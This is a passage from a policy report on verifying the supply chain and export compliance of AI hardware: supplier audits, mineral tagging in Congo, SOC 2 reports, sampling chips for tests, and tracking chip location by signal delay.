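The second row assumes the two signs are independent. If honest start-ups often lack both a website and a company email address, the second sign adds little evidence. An unknown brand and an exporter with no business activity are probably a better combination, because there is less reason for an honest shipment to have both.

A seller like Lenovo has an easier task than customs. It has far fewer customers buying tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI hardware, so it can investigate every one and refuse to ship until it gets an answer.

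### Certificates that pass a claim along

Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), a law firm's advice to sellers, recommends assessing the end user even when the buyer is an American company, and suggests requesting certificates that state the end user and end use. The first recommendation is better than the second. In the Gatekeeper case, a Singapore company signed end-user certificates for 85 processors whose papers described them as other goods. Hsu also gave Lenovo false assurances, apparently without much difficulty.

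A certificate names a company that the seller can contact, and a false one gives prosecutors evidence. But it is only the buyer's signed claim about where the hardware will go.

The United States has nevertheless made certificates central to a much larger check. From December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from certain Chinese makers. It names the contract chipmaker SMIC and two memory makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies.

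An AI server contains many chips besides its processors, including memory, storage and power controllers. The contractor that sells the server to an agency may never have dealt with the companies that made those chips. The act therefore lets contractors reasonably rely on their suppliers' certificates of compliance, and does not require independent audits of those certificates. In May 2024 the regulators who write federal purchasing rules published an advance notice on how to implement the ban, under which bidders would certify compliance after a "reasonable inquiry".

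Additional certificates may add no evidence. Suppose a parts broker falsely certifies that a storage chip was not made by a banned company. The drive maker relies on that certificate to issue its own, the server assembler relies on the drive maker's, and the contractor relies on the assembler's. The agency now has a chain of four certificates. Three were signed in good faith, but they add no evidence about who made the chip.

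Relying on certificates is defensible on practical grounds, because tracing every chip in every server through audits would cost a great deal and most suppliers have no reason to lie about a cheap component. Certificates also lead companies to ask their own suppliers about banned chips when they otherwise might not, which should reveal many that nobody was trying to hide. They are much less effective against a broker who deliberately conceals a chip's origin. To detect that kind of concealment, an agency could open a few servers from its own stock and have a laboratory identify the dies, as TechInsights did with Huawei's processor.

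### When a desk audit is the stronger tool

A desk audit can be better than a visit when the evidence is spread over many sites or many months, as it was with Megaspeed's imports. Advance notice also does not matter if the reviewer gets the records from someone other than the supplier.

How much a desk audit can establish depends on the claim being checked. The checks below are suggestions, and they all assume the reviewer can get the necessary records.

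| Claim | A useful desk check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions | Compare goods shipped with declared working hours | Harassment, illegal recruitment fees |
| Mineral origin | Compare metal shipped with ore bought | Illegal ore recorded as legal ore of the same weight |
| Chip integrity | Ask the chip's maker to confirm the lot number and sale | Circuits altered during manufacture |
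| End use | Compare purchases with power supply and export records | A real data centre working for a forbidden user |

Suppose a smelter buys 1,000 tonnes of tin concentrate containing 60% tin. It can produce at most 600 tonnes of metal from that concentrate. If it sells 750 tonnes without drawing on old stock or scrap, at least 150 tonnes came from a source it has not declared. But if somebody swapped tags at the mine, the weights would still balance even though the declared origin was false.

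Desk audits are most useful for checking end use, because AI servers are expensive, need a lot of power and cross borders with paperwork. The reviewer can also do the work before the seller ships anything. A visit is still necessary to see whether the servers are running, and it will be more useful if the inspector already knows how many there should be. Desk audits are least useful for checking working conditions, because somebody has to talk to the workers, and a questionnaire completed by their manager is no substitute.

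## Whether audits of fabs and cloud providers reach their suppliers

An AI developer that rents computing power has a contract only with its cloud provider. To learn about the companies further up the chain, it relies on audits that others ordered for their own reasons, and most companies mainly audit the suppliers they pay.

### Three ways to reach a sub-supplier

A buyer can require its direct suppliers to follow a code of conduct and to impose the same code on their own suppliers, who should then impose it on theirs. Lawyers call this a flow-down clause. The buyer only has to add a paragraph to a contract, but it rarely learns whether a company at tier 3 signed the code, and a signature doesn't prove that the company follows it.

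A buyer can also send auditors to particular sub-suppliers, but it first has to find out who they are. Tier 1 suppliers may keep their names secret, because a buyer who knows who makes a component could buy it directly. The sub-supplier must then agree to admit auditors working for a company that does not pay it. A buyer can avoid both problems by choosing the component maker and telling its tier 1 supplier to buy from that company.

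The remaining method is to audit a narrow point that all the material passes through. Thousands of companies use tin solder in their products, but far fewer smelters refine the tin. If an industry audits those smelters, its members don't have to trace the route of every product.

### Conditions beyond the first tier

In *On the riskiness of lower‐tier suppliers*, Villena and Gioia (2018) studied the supply networks of three multinationals known as leaders in sustainability, one in the car industry, one in electronics, and one in consumer products and pharmaceuticals. They report that lower-tier suppliers have more violations than tier-1 suppliers, with more acute effects on people and the environment, and that multinationals rarely include them in their sustainability programmes. An article on the research in the newspaper BusinessDay describes lower-tier suppliers' practices as "almost always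 worse".

Three networks are too few to support "almost always". But the companies at the top were leaders, so the sub-suppliers of less careful companies are probably no better. Egels-Zandén used the same reasoning in starting with the toy retailers' favourite suppliers.

The finding may not apply well to chips. In many industries, a higher tier number means a smaller and poorer company, but an AI developer's tier 4 includes TSMC, which has about 90,000 employees and far more money than most server assemblers. The finding is more likely to hold for the many small companies that supply the assembler with cables, brackets and connectors.

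Some sub-suppliers are also better placed than the buyer to audit their own suppliers. *Nexus supplier transparency and supply network accessibility* argues this about suppliers in critical positions in a network. TSMC is an obvious candidate because it buys from plants that make chemicals for fabs and already sends its own experts to some of them. An AI developer would struggle to get into such a plant, let alone understand what it saw there.

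### How far TSMC's audits go

In 2025, TSMC collected self-assessment questionnaires from all 1,429 tier 1 suppliers it had identified the year before. These are companies that receive more than three orders a year, worth over NT$5 million (about $160,000). TSMC then used the answers and its own assessments to narrow the list.

| Group | Number | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 suppliers | 1,429 | Questionnaire |
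| "Significant" tier 1 suppliers | 396 | Candidates for an audit |
| "Significant" smelters beyond tier 1 | 198 | Documents from the smelter |
| High-risk significant suppliers | 123 | Audit |

TSMC counts 193 audits of high-risk suppliers that year, 180 on site and 13 remote. Its own staff conducted 123, and outside firms approved by the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA) conducted 70. If every audit was of a different company, TSMC covered 14% of its tier 1 suppliers. If its staff audited each of the 123 high-risk suppliers once and the outside firms audited only suppliers from that same group, it covered 9%.

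Coverage of working conditions was probably lower still. TSMC's own teams seem to focus on supply risk, product quality and safety, and to leave labour standards mostly to the outside firms, whose 70 audits could have reached at most 5% of tier 1 suppliers. Total audits fell from 220 in 2024 to 193 in 2025, while questionnaires rose from 1,294 to 1,429.

TSMC has good reason to concentrate on risky suppliers, since auditing the riskiest 9% should catch much more than 9% of violations. But the selection depends partly on how suppliers describe themselves in questionnaires, so a supplier can make a visit less likely by lying about problems such as weak fire protection. Auditing some randomly chosen suppliers as well would weaken the incentive to lie and help TSMC estimate how many violations the questionnaires miss.

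TSMC's wastewater programme shows how it narrows its list of suppliers. TSMC (2026) surveyed 425 makers of critical raw materials on whether they discharge wastewater into natural waters, how much they discharge, and whether it contains certain pollutants. It then sent its own wastewater experts to the 15 highest-risk suppliers, where they made 140 recommendations. By July 2026, the suppliers had carried out 85.7% of them.

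Those three questions measure how much damage a failure would do, but not how well the supplier treats its water. They are a sensible way to choose which suppliers to visit first, and the answers are harder to fake than a claim to have good procedures. But TSMC still knows little about water treatment at the other 410 sites. The 15 visited sites were unusual, so the others may not have nine problems each, but they probably have some.

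Suppliers know in advance about at least some of TSMC's audits. TSMC carried out 43 re-audits in 2025 and says it held pre-audit meetings for them. It also ran its first briefings on RBA audits, where 65 suppliers learned about the requirements and past cases. These briefings help suppliers that break the rules through ignorance, but they also show those that break them knowingly which documents to have ready.

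TSMC says it has not ended its relationship with any supplier because of negative impacts, and that all audited suppliers complete their improvement plans. Its suppliers may really be improving, as the RBA hopes. But suppliers also have no recent example of TSMC dropping a company for bad conduct, and in the model of a supplier's choice, the size of the expected loss from being dropped deters violations.

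### What happens to the code beyond tier 1

TSMC requires its direct suppliers to comply with its code of conduct but only "encourages" them to extend the code to their own suppliers. Its auditors are stricter, and list failure to extend the code as a finding. The direct supplier corrects this by having its own suppliers sign and comply with the code. An auditor visiting the direct supplier can confirm the signatures in a few minutes, but would have to visit those other companies to check their compliance.

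In the 2025 questionnaires, 81% of suppliers claimed to have criteria for judging their own suppliers' performance on sustainability. If 81% of companies at each tier passed the code on, it would reach about 66% of companies two steps beyond TSMC's direct suppliers and 53% of those three steps beyond. These estimates are generous, because having criteria is easier than applying them, and smaller companies further up the chain are less likely to have any.

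Directly auditing every company in the supply chain is impractical. If each of TSMC's 1,429 suppliers had ten suppliers of its own, with no overlap, the next tier would contain 14,290 companies. At 193 audits a year, TSMC would need 74 years to audit each of them once.

Other technology companies do not generally do better. KnowTheChain, a benchmark run by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, scores companies on how they deal with forced labour in their supply chains, with indicators on recruitment, purchasing, monitoring and workers' right to organise. The 45 large companies in the latest ranking scored an average of 20 out of 100, and only three scored above 50, according to the Centre's *Forced labour remains a huge risk in tech industry supply chains* (2025). The Centre's *KnowTheChain ICT benchmark 2025* singles out tracing and disclosing suppliers as a crucial gap.

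A low score is better evidence of weak or undisclosed checks than of bad working conditions. A company that traces its suppliers privately and publishes nothing would also score low. Computing's *Tech industry is failing to root out forced labour in supply chains* (2025) dates the research to June to December 2024, so it does not reflect later changes such as TSMC's new platform for tracking suppliers' human rights performance.

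TSMC reports that 100% of its minerals come from responsible sources. In 2025 it audited three suppliers on their mineral sourcing and received documents from the significant smelters, so the 100% figure depends mostly on other organisations' checks at the smelters.

### Smelters as a narrow point

The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), a programme of the RBA, arranges independent assessments of smelters and refiners and publishes a list of those that meet its standard. In a presentation to the chip industry, RMI (2025) calls smelters the "pinch point" between the miners and traders upstream and the many manufacturers downstream. Electronics and car companies use the same smelters, so one assessment can serve all of them.

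Manufacturers find out which smelters they depend on by sending a standard form up the supply chain. A server assembler asks its component makers, who ask their own suppliers, until the form reaches a company that can name the smelter. The assembler then compares the names with the RMI's list. Suppliers fill in the forms themselves, so one that buys from a smelter missing from the list can omit that smelter. The method was meant to spare buyers from investigating their suppliers, but it relies on those suppliers being honest.

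The list grew from 259 smelters and refiners in 2018 to 313 in 2025, but all of the growth was in newly covered minerals.

| Material | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tin | 74 | 53 |
| Tantalum | 40 | 35 |
| Tungsten | 42 | 35 |
| Gold | 103 | 91 |
| Cobalt | 0 | 54 |
| Copper | 0 | 13 |
| Nickel, lithium, silver, zinc and mica | 0 | 32 |

For the four metals that the programme has covered longest, the number of smelters on the list fell by 17%, from 259 to 214. The totals do not show whether smelters closed, merged, failed an assessment or left the programme. Only 13 copper producers were on the list, which matters for AI hardware because copper carries current through the circuit boards and power cables in data centres.

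Auditing a narrow point in the supply chain works well if the evidence the buyer wants originates there or survives that far. The foundry rule uses fabs this way, since a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips and can measure the dies they produce. A smelter is less useful for verifying mineral origin, because its only evidence is the tags and papers that came with the ore. An assessor can therefore make no mistakes at the smelter and still approve metal from a mine controlled by an armed group.

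### Mine tags in eastern Congo

Much of that upstream evidence comes from ITSCI, a scheme that the International Tin Association began in 2009 for tin, tantalum and tungsten ore from central Africa. Government agents acting for ITSCI seal and tag bags of ore before transport. A tag indicates that the ore came from a mine that has passed an inspection for problems such as armed groups and child labour. In 2018 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose guidance sets the international standard for mineral sourcing, found that ITSCI's standard was fully aligned with that guidance.

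Global Witness, a campaign group, argues in *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022) that practice was very different. It sent researchers to more than ten mining areas in the Congolese provinces of North and South Kivu, interviewed over 90 people, and reviewed dozens of videos recorded by local researchers.

Global Witness' strongest evidence compares official statistics on tagged ore with government and industry officials' estimates of how much the approved mines could have produced, so it doesn't depend on witnesses to a crime. At Lubuhu, Global Witness found that agents tagged about 15 times as much tin ore in the first quarter of 2021 as the two approved mines nearby produced. At that ratio, at least 93% of the ore came from somewhere else. Global Witness' *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022) puts the share from illicit sources at around 90% in Luhago sector and 80% in Nzibira sector.

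Estimates of how much miners dig out with hand tools are rough. If the mines really produced twice as much as officials thought, the share from elsewhere would fall from 93% to 87% at Lubuhu and from 80% to 60% in Nzibira, but it would still be more than half in both places.

The interviews suggest how the ore got its tags. One trader told Global Witness that he had declared ore as coming from a mine that everyone knew had been inactive for a year. A government official at another site said he didn't need to know where ore came from to tag it. An approved mine that produces nothing is very useful to a launderer because it supplies a legitimate name and has no ore of its own to account for.

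"Illicit" ore here includes more than conflict ore. A mine may lack approval because no inspector has been there, and sales of its ore may not have funded any armed group. Global Witness says a significant portion of the ore was linked to conflict and human rights abuses, including some from a mine where a militia forces people to work. That is a serious claim, but a weaker one than saying 90% was conflict ore.

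ITSCI called the Global Witness report unbalanced and lacking in evidence, according to Mining Weekly's *ITSCI says Global Witness report lacks balance, evidence*. In its fuller reply, ITSCI (2022) treats fraud about origin as a risk that the OECD guidance allows companies to reduce over time. It also says Global Witness wrongly implied that tags guarantee conflict-free ore, and ignored the role of local knowledge, spot checks and engagement. ITSCI disputed the data in one case. Global Witness answered that those figures came from the tagging agents' own statistics on individual shipments, and that ITSCI had not contradicted the report's main allegations.

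ITSCI is right that refusing to buy from a region whenever there is fraud would punish honest miners, many of whom have few other ways to earn a living. But its argument does not help a company at the other end of the chain, because the paperwork leaves out the local knowledge and the uncertainty that ITSCI describes. The smelter gets a tag, the component maker gets the smelter's name, and the server assembler gets a form on which every smelter is approved. If a smelter bought a tenth of its ore from a site like Lubuhu, about 9% of its metal would have a false origin, but the form would list it like any other smelter.

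Global Witness wants ITSCI to publish how much ore it tags from each mine, so that anyone could compare that amount with what the mine could plausibly produce. Comparing weights at the smelter would not reveal false tags, because a false tag does not change the ore's weight.

The dispute has since reached Apple, which buys electronics components rather than ore. In December 2024 the Congolese government filed criminal complaints in France and Belgium against Apple subsidiaries, accusing them of using minerals from the conflict. Apple disputed the claims and said it had told its suppliers to stop sourcing the metals from Congo and Rwanda. Suppliers have to pass that instruction up the chain through the same series of contracts as a code of conduct, and a smelter can obey it only if it knows where its ore came from. Smugglers could respond by declaring that the ore comes from a third country.

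### Where no credible visit is possible

Auditors cannot do their job at all in Xinjiang, in north-west China. The Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims there and runs labour programmes that many governments and researchers regard as coercive. In 2020 several international audit firms stopped offering labour audits in the region. A worker who tells an auditor that the state forced them to take a job is accusing the authorities, and the auditor cannot protect that worker afterwards.

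This is worse than ordinary coaching, because interviewing workers away from the site does not help if they fear the police more than the manager. Arriving unannounced would not help either. A clean report from such a visit would be close to worthless, because an auditor would hear the same answers whether or not the work was forced. The report could even do harm by giving the buyer a document to show customs.

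Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, US customs officers presume that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involve forced labour, and they block them unless the importer has clear and convincing evidence to the contrary. Importers therefore usually try to show that their goods contain nothing from the region, rather than that the work was voluntary. Investigators can investigate a claim about origin through purchase and transport records, without interviewing frightened workers.

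The origin of a part is not easy to prove either. Xinjiang is a large producer of aluminium, which goes into server cases and heat sinks, and manufacturers mix metal from different smelters when they melt it down. Chinese authorities have also moved Uyghur workers to factories elsewhere in China, so a record could correctly show that a part came from another province without showing whether those workers made it.

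### What a SOC 2 report covers

Cloud providers are the developer's tier 1 suppliers. Large ones don't usually let each customer inspect their data centres, and offer a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report instead. For this report, an independent accountant assesses the provider's controls, meaning the procedures and devices it uses to prevent or detect problems. Security is always in scope, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

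The report describes the company's system in detail, including its controls, and gives the accountant's opinion on them. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. If the provider says it cancels a departing employee's access to the data centre within 24 hours, the accountant might test this for a type 2 report by picking 25 people from the list of everyone who left that year and checking when their badges stopped working.

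This has an advantage over a factory visit because the accountant chooses samples from past months. To hide a problem, the company would have to alter its logs, not just tidy up on the day. But the company chooses and pays the accountant, who works mainly from the company's records. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body behind the reports, says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services. The allegations are unproven, but they concern the part of the system that customers have to take on trust.

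Many service companies rely on other service companies. A cloud provider may put its servers in a building that a data-centre operator owns and guards. If the provider needs the operator's controls to meet its own commitments, the operator is a "subservice organisation". AICPA (2022) notes that the provider's management may choose between two ways of dealing with a subservice organisation.

Under the inclusive method, the accountant also tests the operator's relevant controls, such as the locks and visitor logs at the building. The carve-out method excludes those controls, but Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that the provider must still describe the operator's services and the types of controls it expects the operator to have. The report might state that the provider expects the operator to restrict entry to its building, without giving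 any evidence that the operator does.

Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a help page from a compliance software company, describes the inclusive method as "not commonly used". The method requires the operator to cooperate with an accountant it did not hire. The operator may reasonably prefer to commission one report and give it to all its customers, which is cheaper for everyone.

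The customer then has to combine the reports. If the provider's report covers January to December and the building operator's covers the year to the end of September, the customer has no audited evidence for October to December about who could enter the building. The operator can write a letter saying that nothing has changed, but the letter is unaudited. The operator's report may also exclude the company that supplies its guards, in which case the customer needs a third report. A customer who files the provider's report without reading its list of expected controls could easily think it covers everything.

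This is a choice rather than a technical limit. AICPA also has a separate examination of cybersecurity risk management, in which a company's management is responsible for all the controls in its programme, including those that third parties operate, and must describe them all.

### Why hardware makers fall outside it

A cloud provider's audit report usually does not name the company that built its servers, even as a supplier carved out of the audit. Linford & Company, an audit firm, distinguishes ordinary vendors from subservice organisations, whose controls the service company relies on to meet its commitments. A server assembler is usually an ordinary vendor. It only delivers a product, and the provider meets its security commitments through its own controls, such as encryption and access rules, so the report does not need to mention the assembler's factory.

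A cloud provider's audit includes some evidence about its vendors. The standard criteria cover whether the provider assesses and manages the risks from its vendors and business partners. An accountant can check that it keeps a list of suppliers, ranks them by risk and reviews them every year. But a provider can pass that test by reviewing a questionnaire from the assembler on schedule, even if the answers are false.

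A SOC 2 report therefore provides almost no evidence about factory labour or mineral origin. It can provide a little evidence about chip integrity if the provider's controls include checking seals and firmware (the software built into a device) when servers arrive, though these checks would not find an altered circuit. It is more useful for checking end use. An accountant might test asset registers, badge logs and records of equipment leaving the building, which help show whether servers are still where the provider says they are. A customer would have to read the report to see whether the accountant tested these records.

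A customer has to rely on the provider's supply-chain programme for evidence about the factories. CCLA, a British investment manager, reports that Microsoft bought from over 19,000 directly contracted suppliers in 108 countries in 2024. This figure is little help in judging audit coverage because it presumably includes law firms and caterers as well as server makers. CCLA also says that Microsoft's cloud hardware division now uses on-site analysis in its wider risk assessments, so at least some of the relevant factories are being visited.

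Beyond tier 1, Microsoft depends on flow-down, meaning that it expects its suppliers to manage sub-tier suppliers through their own contracts. Microsoft's *Conflict Minerals Report for 2025 Reporting Year* describes many layers of suppliers between the company and the mines and smelters, and says that contracts oblige direct suppliers to disclose their sourcing through the RMI's forms. The report follows the framework of Microsoft Devices, the division behind its own-brand hardware, so it does not prove that anyone has traced the metals in the servers Microsoft rents out.

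Google has started to identify companies further up its supply chain. Its *2025 Statement Against Modern Slavery* describes a new programme that uses software and research to map the sub-suppliers of its consumer products and its "technical infrastructure", which includes its data centres. Google also sponsored training on ethical recruitment for 13 suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region. Mapping sub-suppliers is not the same as auditing them, but it is the right place to start because a company must know who they are before it can audit them.

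To judge any of these programmes, a customer would need to know how many hardware suppliers the provider has at each tier, how many were visited in the past year, and how much notice they got. An AI developer with its own supplier code has the same problem, because the code binds only the cloud provider, and only if the provider agrees to sign it. Whether the code reaches the provider's suppliers depends on the provider's contracts with them. A large developer could instead make its next order conditional on getting those three figures.

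### From a tungsten mine to a rented server

Suppose a developer rents servers whose processors contain tungsten that came from central Africa and reached the fab as a gas. Assume that every company in this hypothetical supply chain takes part in its industry's usual audits.

| Company | Audit | What the auditor examines | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, tier 1 | SOC 2 examination | Security of data centres and systems | The factories that made the servers |
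| Server assembler, tier 2 | VAP | Working conditions | Whether the chips are genuine, where the servers go |
| Chip designer, tier 3 | Possibly none | Nothing, though it may audit its own suppliers | Its own handling of design files |
| Fab, tier 4 | VAP | Conditions of production workers | Most engineers, the chip's circuits |
| Gas maker, tier 5 | The fab's questionnaire, perhaps a visit | Safety, quality, sometimes labour | Whatever it misreports if nobody visits |
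| Smelter, tier 6 | RMI assessment | Ore purchases and sourcing checks | Whether the tags are true |
| Mine | Inspection and tagging | Security and declared origin | Ore that arrives from elsewhere |

Suppose a militia forces people to dig the ore, which then gets a tag from an approved mine nearby. The smelter's assessor sees matching tags and records, and every company downstream can truthfully report that it uses an approved smelter. Only people at the mine and the tagging site have a realistic chance of noticing.

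A migrant worker at the gas maker who paid an illegal recruitment fee is somewhat easier to find. If the fab sends labour auditors to 5% of its suppliers a year, as TSMC seems to do, and they detect 60% of such cases, they have a 3% chance of finding this one. The fab then has to tell the designer, who has to tell the assembler, and so on through the cloud provider to the developer. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the developer has about a 1% chance of hearing about the case that year. If the fab had correctly marked the gas maker as risky and audited a quarter of such companies, the developer's chance would be 6%.

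None of the audits in the table includes a laboratory test of the processor, so none would detect changes to the chip's circuits.

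## Checks that depend less on the supplier's preparation

A buyer who suspects that somebody has altered a processor's circuits can take the processor apart. If the buyer picks the processor from its own stock, advance notice doesn't help the supplier. Other checks similarly avoid the supplier's preparation by using a signal from the chip, a count at the factory gate or a worker's account given off-site. All of these checks cost something, and a determined cheat can evade each one.

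### How many units to test

Suppose that a share f of the units in a delivery is false. One unit chosen at random is genuine with probability 1 − f, and n units are all genuine with probability of about (1 − f)^n. This gives the chance that n tests find at least one false unit:

Chance of finding a false unit = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of false units | Tests for a 90% chance | Tests for a 99% chance |
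|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The size of the delivery hardly affects the chance of finding a false unit. If 10% of the units are false, 22 tests have a 90% chance of finding at least one in a delivery of 10,000 and a 93% chance in a delivery of 100.

The formula holds only if the test detects every false unit tested. If it detects only one in ten, a delivery with 10% false units takes 230 tests instead of 22. If it detects none, more tests won't help. The kind of test can therefore matter more than the number. Where every unit is a non-working replica, like the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, switching on a single one is enough. But switching on a processor with an added circuit wouldn't reveal the change, because the processor would start up normally.

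| Test | What it can find | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the unit on | Non-working replicas | Anything that works |
| Ask the chip to prove its identity | Counterfeits, swapped labels | A genuine chip with altered circuits |
| Measure its electrical behaviour | Worn or substandard parts | A circuit that stays inactive until triggered |
| Strip and image its layers | Added, missing or changed circuits | A change already in the design files |

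The second test relies on a secret key inside the chip. Nvidia fuses such keys onto its H100 processors during manufacture, according to Ansari's (2026) review of 20 proposed mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. An inspector can send the chip a random number and check the signed reply, which cannot be faked with a sticker.

Imaging is the most thorough test, but it destroys the chip. At an assumed price of $30,000 per processor, 22 tests would destroy $660,000 worth of hardware and 230 tests $6.9 million worth, not counting laboratory fees. A buyer may need far fewer tests if the tampering took place at the fab, because a change to a mask, the patterned plate used to print circuits, appears in every chip printed with it. In that case, examining one chip completely could reveal more than quickly testing a thousand.

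The laboratory also needs something to compare the images with, but the chip's designer holds the design files and may refuse to share them. If a dishonest employee put the extra circuit into the design, the chip will match the files. A supplier that knows which customer tests its chips can also send that customer only good ones, so a cautious buyer would order some units through another company.

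Sampling could also help check mineral origin if it happens before the smelter mixes the ore. At Lubuhu in eastern Congo, where Global Witness's figures implied that at least 93% of the ore had false tags, two randomly chosen bags would almost certainly include at least one with a false tag. A laboratory could detect the false tag only if it had reference samples and if ore from neighbouring mines differed enough, which it may not.

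### Trusted suppliers and evidence from the part

The US Defense Department has tried to ensure chip integrity by choosing which suppliers to trust. Its Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits companies as trusted suppliers for steps such as design, mask-making, fabrication and packaging. It assesses their ownership, staff and security procedures, and how they protect parts moving between steps.

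Accreditation is still an audit of the company, though a more demanding one than a commercial customer's factory visit. A trusted employee can betray that trust, and a company's conduct can change after accreditation. The larger drawback is that requiring accreditation limits the choice of suppliers. The Pentagon buys a small share of the world's chips, and the most advanced fabs are commercial plants, largely in Taiwan, whose owners have little reason to reorganise them for such a small customer.

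The department has therefore moved towards what it calls quantifiable assurance, which relies on measurements taken during production and tests of the finished part. In principle, this allows it to buy from a fab it does not fully trust. But the fab supplies the production data and could alter them, just as a factory can alter its payroll records. The data are much better evidence if the buyer remeasures some of the chips itself.

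### How a chip can show where it is

A laboratory test cannot show where a chip will be next month. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2026) distinguishes three things an exporter may want to verify: the chip's location, who owns or can access it, and what they use it for. Location is the easiest to measure remotely.

The leading method for verifying a chip's location is to time a signal. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald describes how a "landmark server" at a known location contacts the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. The signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres from the server for each millisecond the round trip takes.

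Suppose a buyer says its chips are in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 5 milliseconds. That chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server, because its owner can slow the reply down but cannot speed it up. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so this chip is not in China. A reply after 25 milliseconds would prove much less, because a congested network can delay a reply from a nearby chip.

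The method is harder to use near a border. The Chinese city of Nanning is only about 320 kilometres from Hanoi, so a landmark server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 2 milliseconds to rule out Nanning. Signals in fibre-optic cables travel at roughly two thirds of the speed of light, and cables rarely run straight, so a data centre that really is in Vietnam might still fail that test unless a landmark server were close by.

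IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours these delay-based schemes over other methods. According to Ansari, it estimates that a scheme with several dozen landmark servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Even ten times that cost would be a small fraction of the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China within a few weeks in 2025.

A smuggler could defeat the method by stealing the chip's secret key, but not by relaying the signal from Malaysia to a chip in China, because relaying would slow the reply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies key theft as the main security problem, because anyone with the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. For example, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could answer for a processor in Shenzhen. If every chip has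 its own key, the smuggler must repeat the theft for each one, but a design flaw could make that easy.

A chip also cannot respond while it is in a box, so the method provides no evidence during shipping or storage. However, a customer whose chips do not respond for months should have to explain why.

These weaknesses are a good reason to keep some inspectors. The *export controls* page from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reports that signal-based checks are more cost-effective than physical inspections, and that the best system would probably add a small number of inspections to them. An inspector could pick 22 chips at random from those reported to be in a building and ask to see each one. If someone were using stolen keys to answer for 10% of the reported chips, the inspector would have a 90% chance of finding out.

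### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already sells its customers a version of this technology. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the company had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The product, called Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and the program sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, Fleet Intelligence can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

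At first customers could choose whether to use Nvidia's monitoring software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia later required cloud providers in South-East Asia to use the software if they wanted to become official partners. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software from all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

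It matters whether reporting is compulsory, because smugglers will not install tracking software on the chips they divert. A chip's failure to report is suspicious only if reporting is compulsory, in which case the seller can find such chips by comparing the serial numbers it sold with those that report. Suppose 100,000 chips should report, but smugglers have diverted 500, and 2% of the rest are broken or in storage. About 2,500 chips then fail to report, and about one in five of those has been diverted. An inspector who asked to see 11 of them at random would have a better than 90% chance of discovering the diversion. To have the same chance when choosing from all 100,000, the inspector would need to ask for about 460.

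Nvidia's requirement may not work this way. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software will help verify chips' identity and location during BIS inspections, and that Nvidia will make its own visits after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for customers who don't comply. Before the announcement, it did not automatically receive location data from every customer. If nobody looks at the data between inspections, the requirement loses much of its advantage over an announced audit.

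The software's coverage is also limited, at just over 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, while Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in November that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one". A count of installed chips does not explain the missing ones, but comparing serial numbers would at least identify them.

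A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent processors in Malaysia without moving any hardware. New Commerce Department rules on such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Enforcing them depends on cloud providers knowing who their customers are, which customers can again hide with false names and shell companies.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, days after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges (ZDNet Korea, 2026). By early December it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves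 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

Its effect will depend on what the Commerce Department accepts as a "chip security mechanism". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as the options. An attestation is the weakest form of desk audit, as the Sophgo case showed. Eastland says the version for the defence bill requires location tracking or "inventory monitoring", so it still leaves a choice of method.

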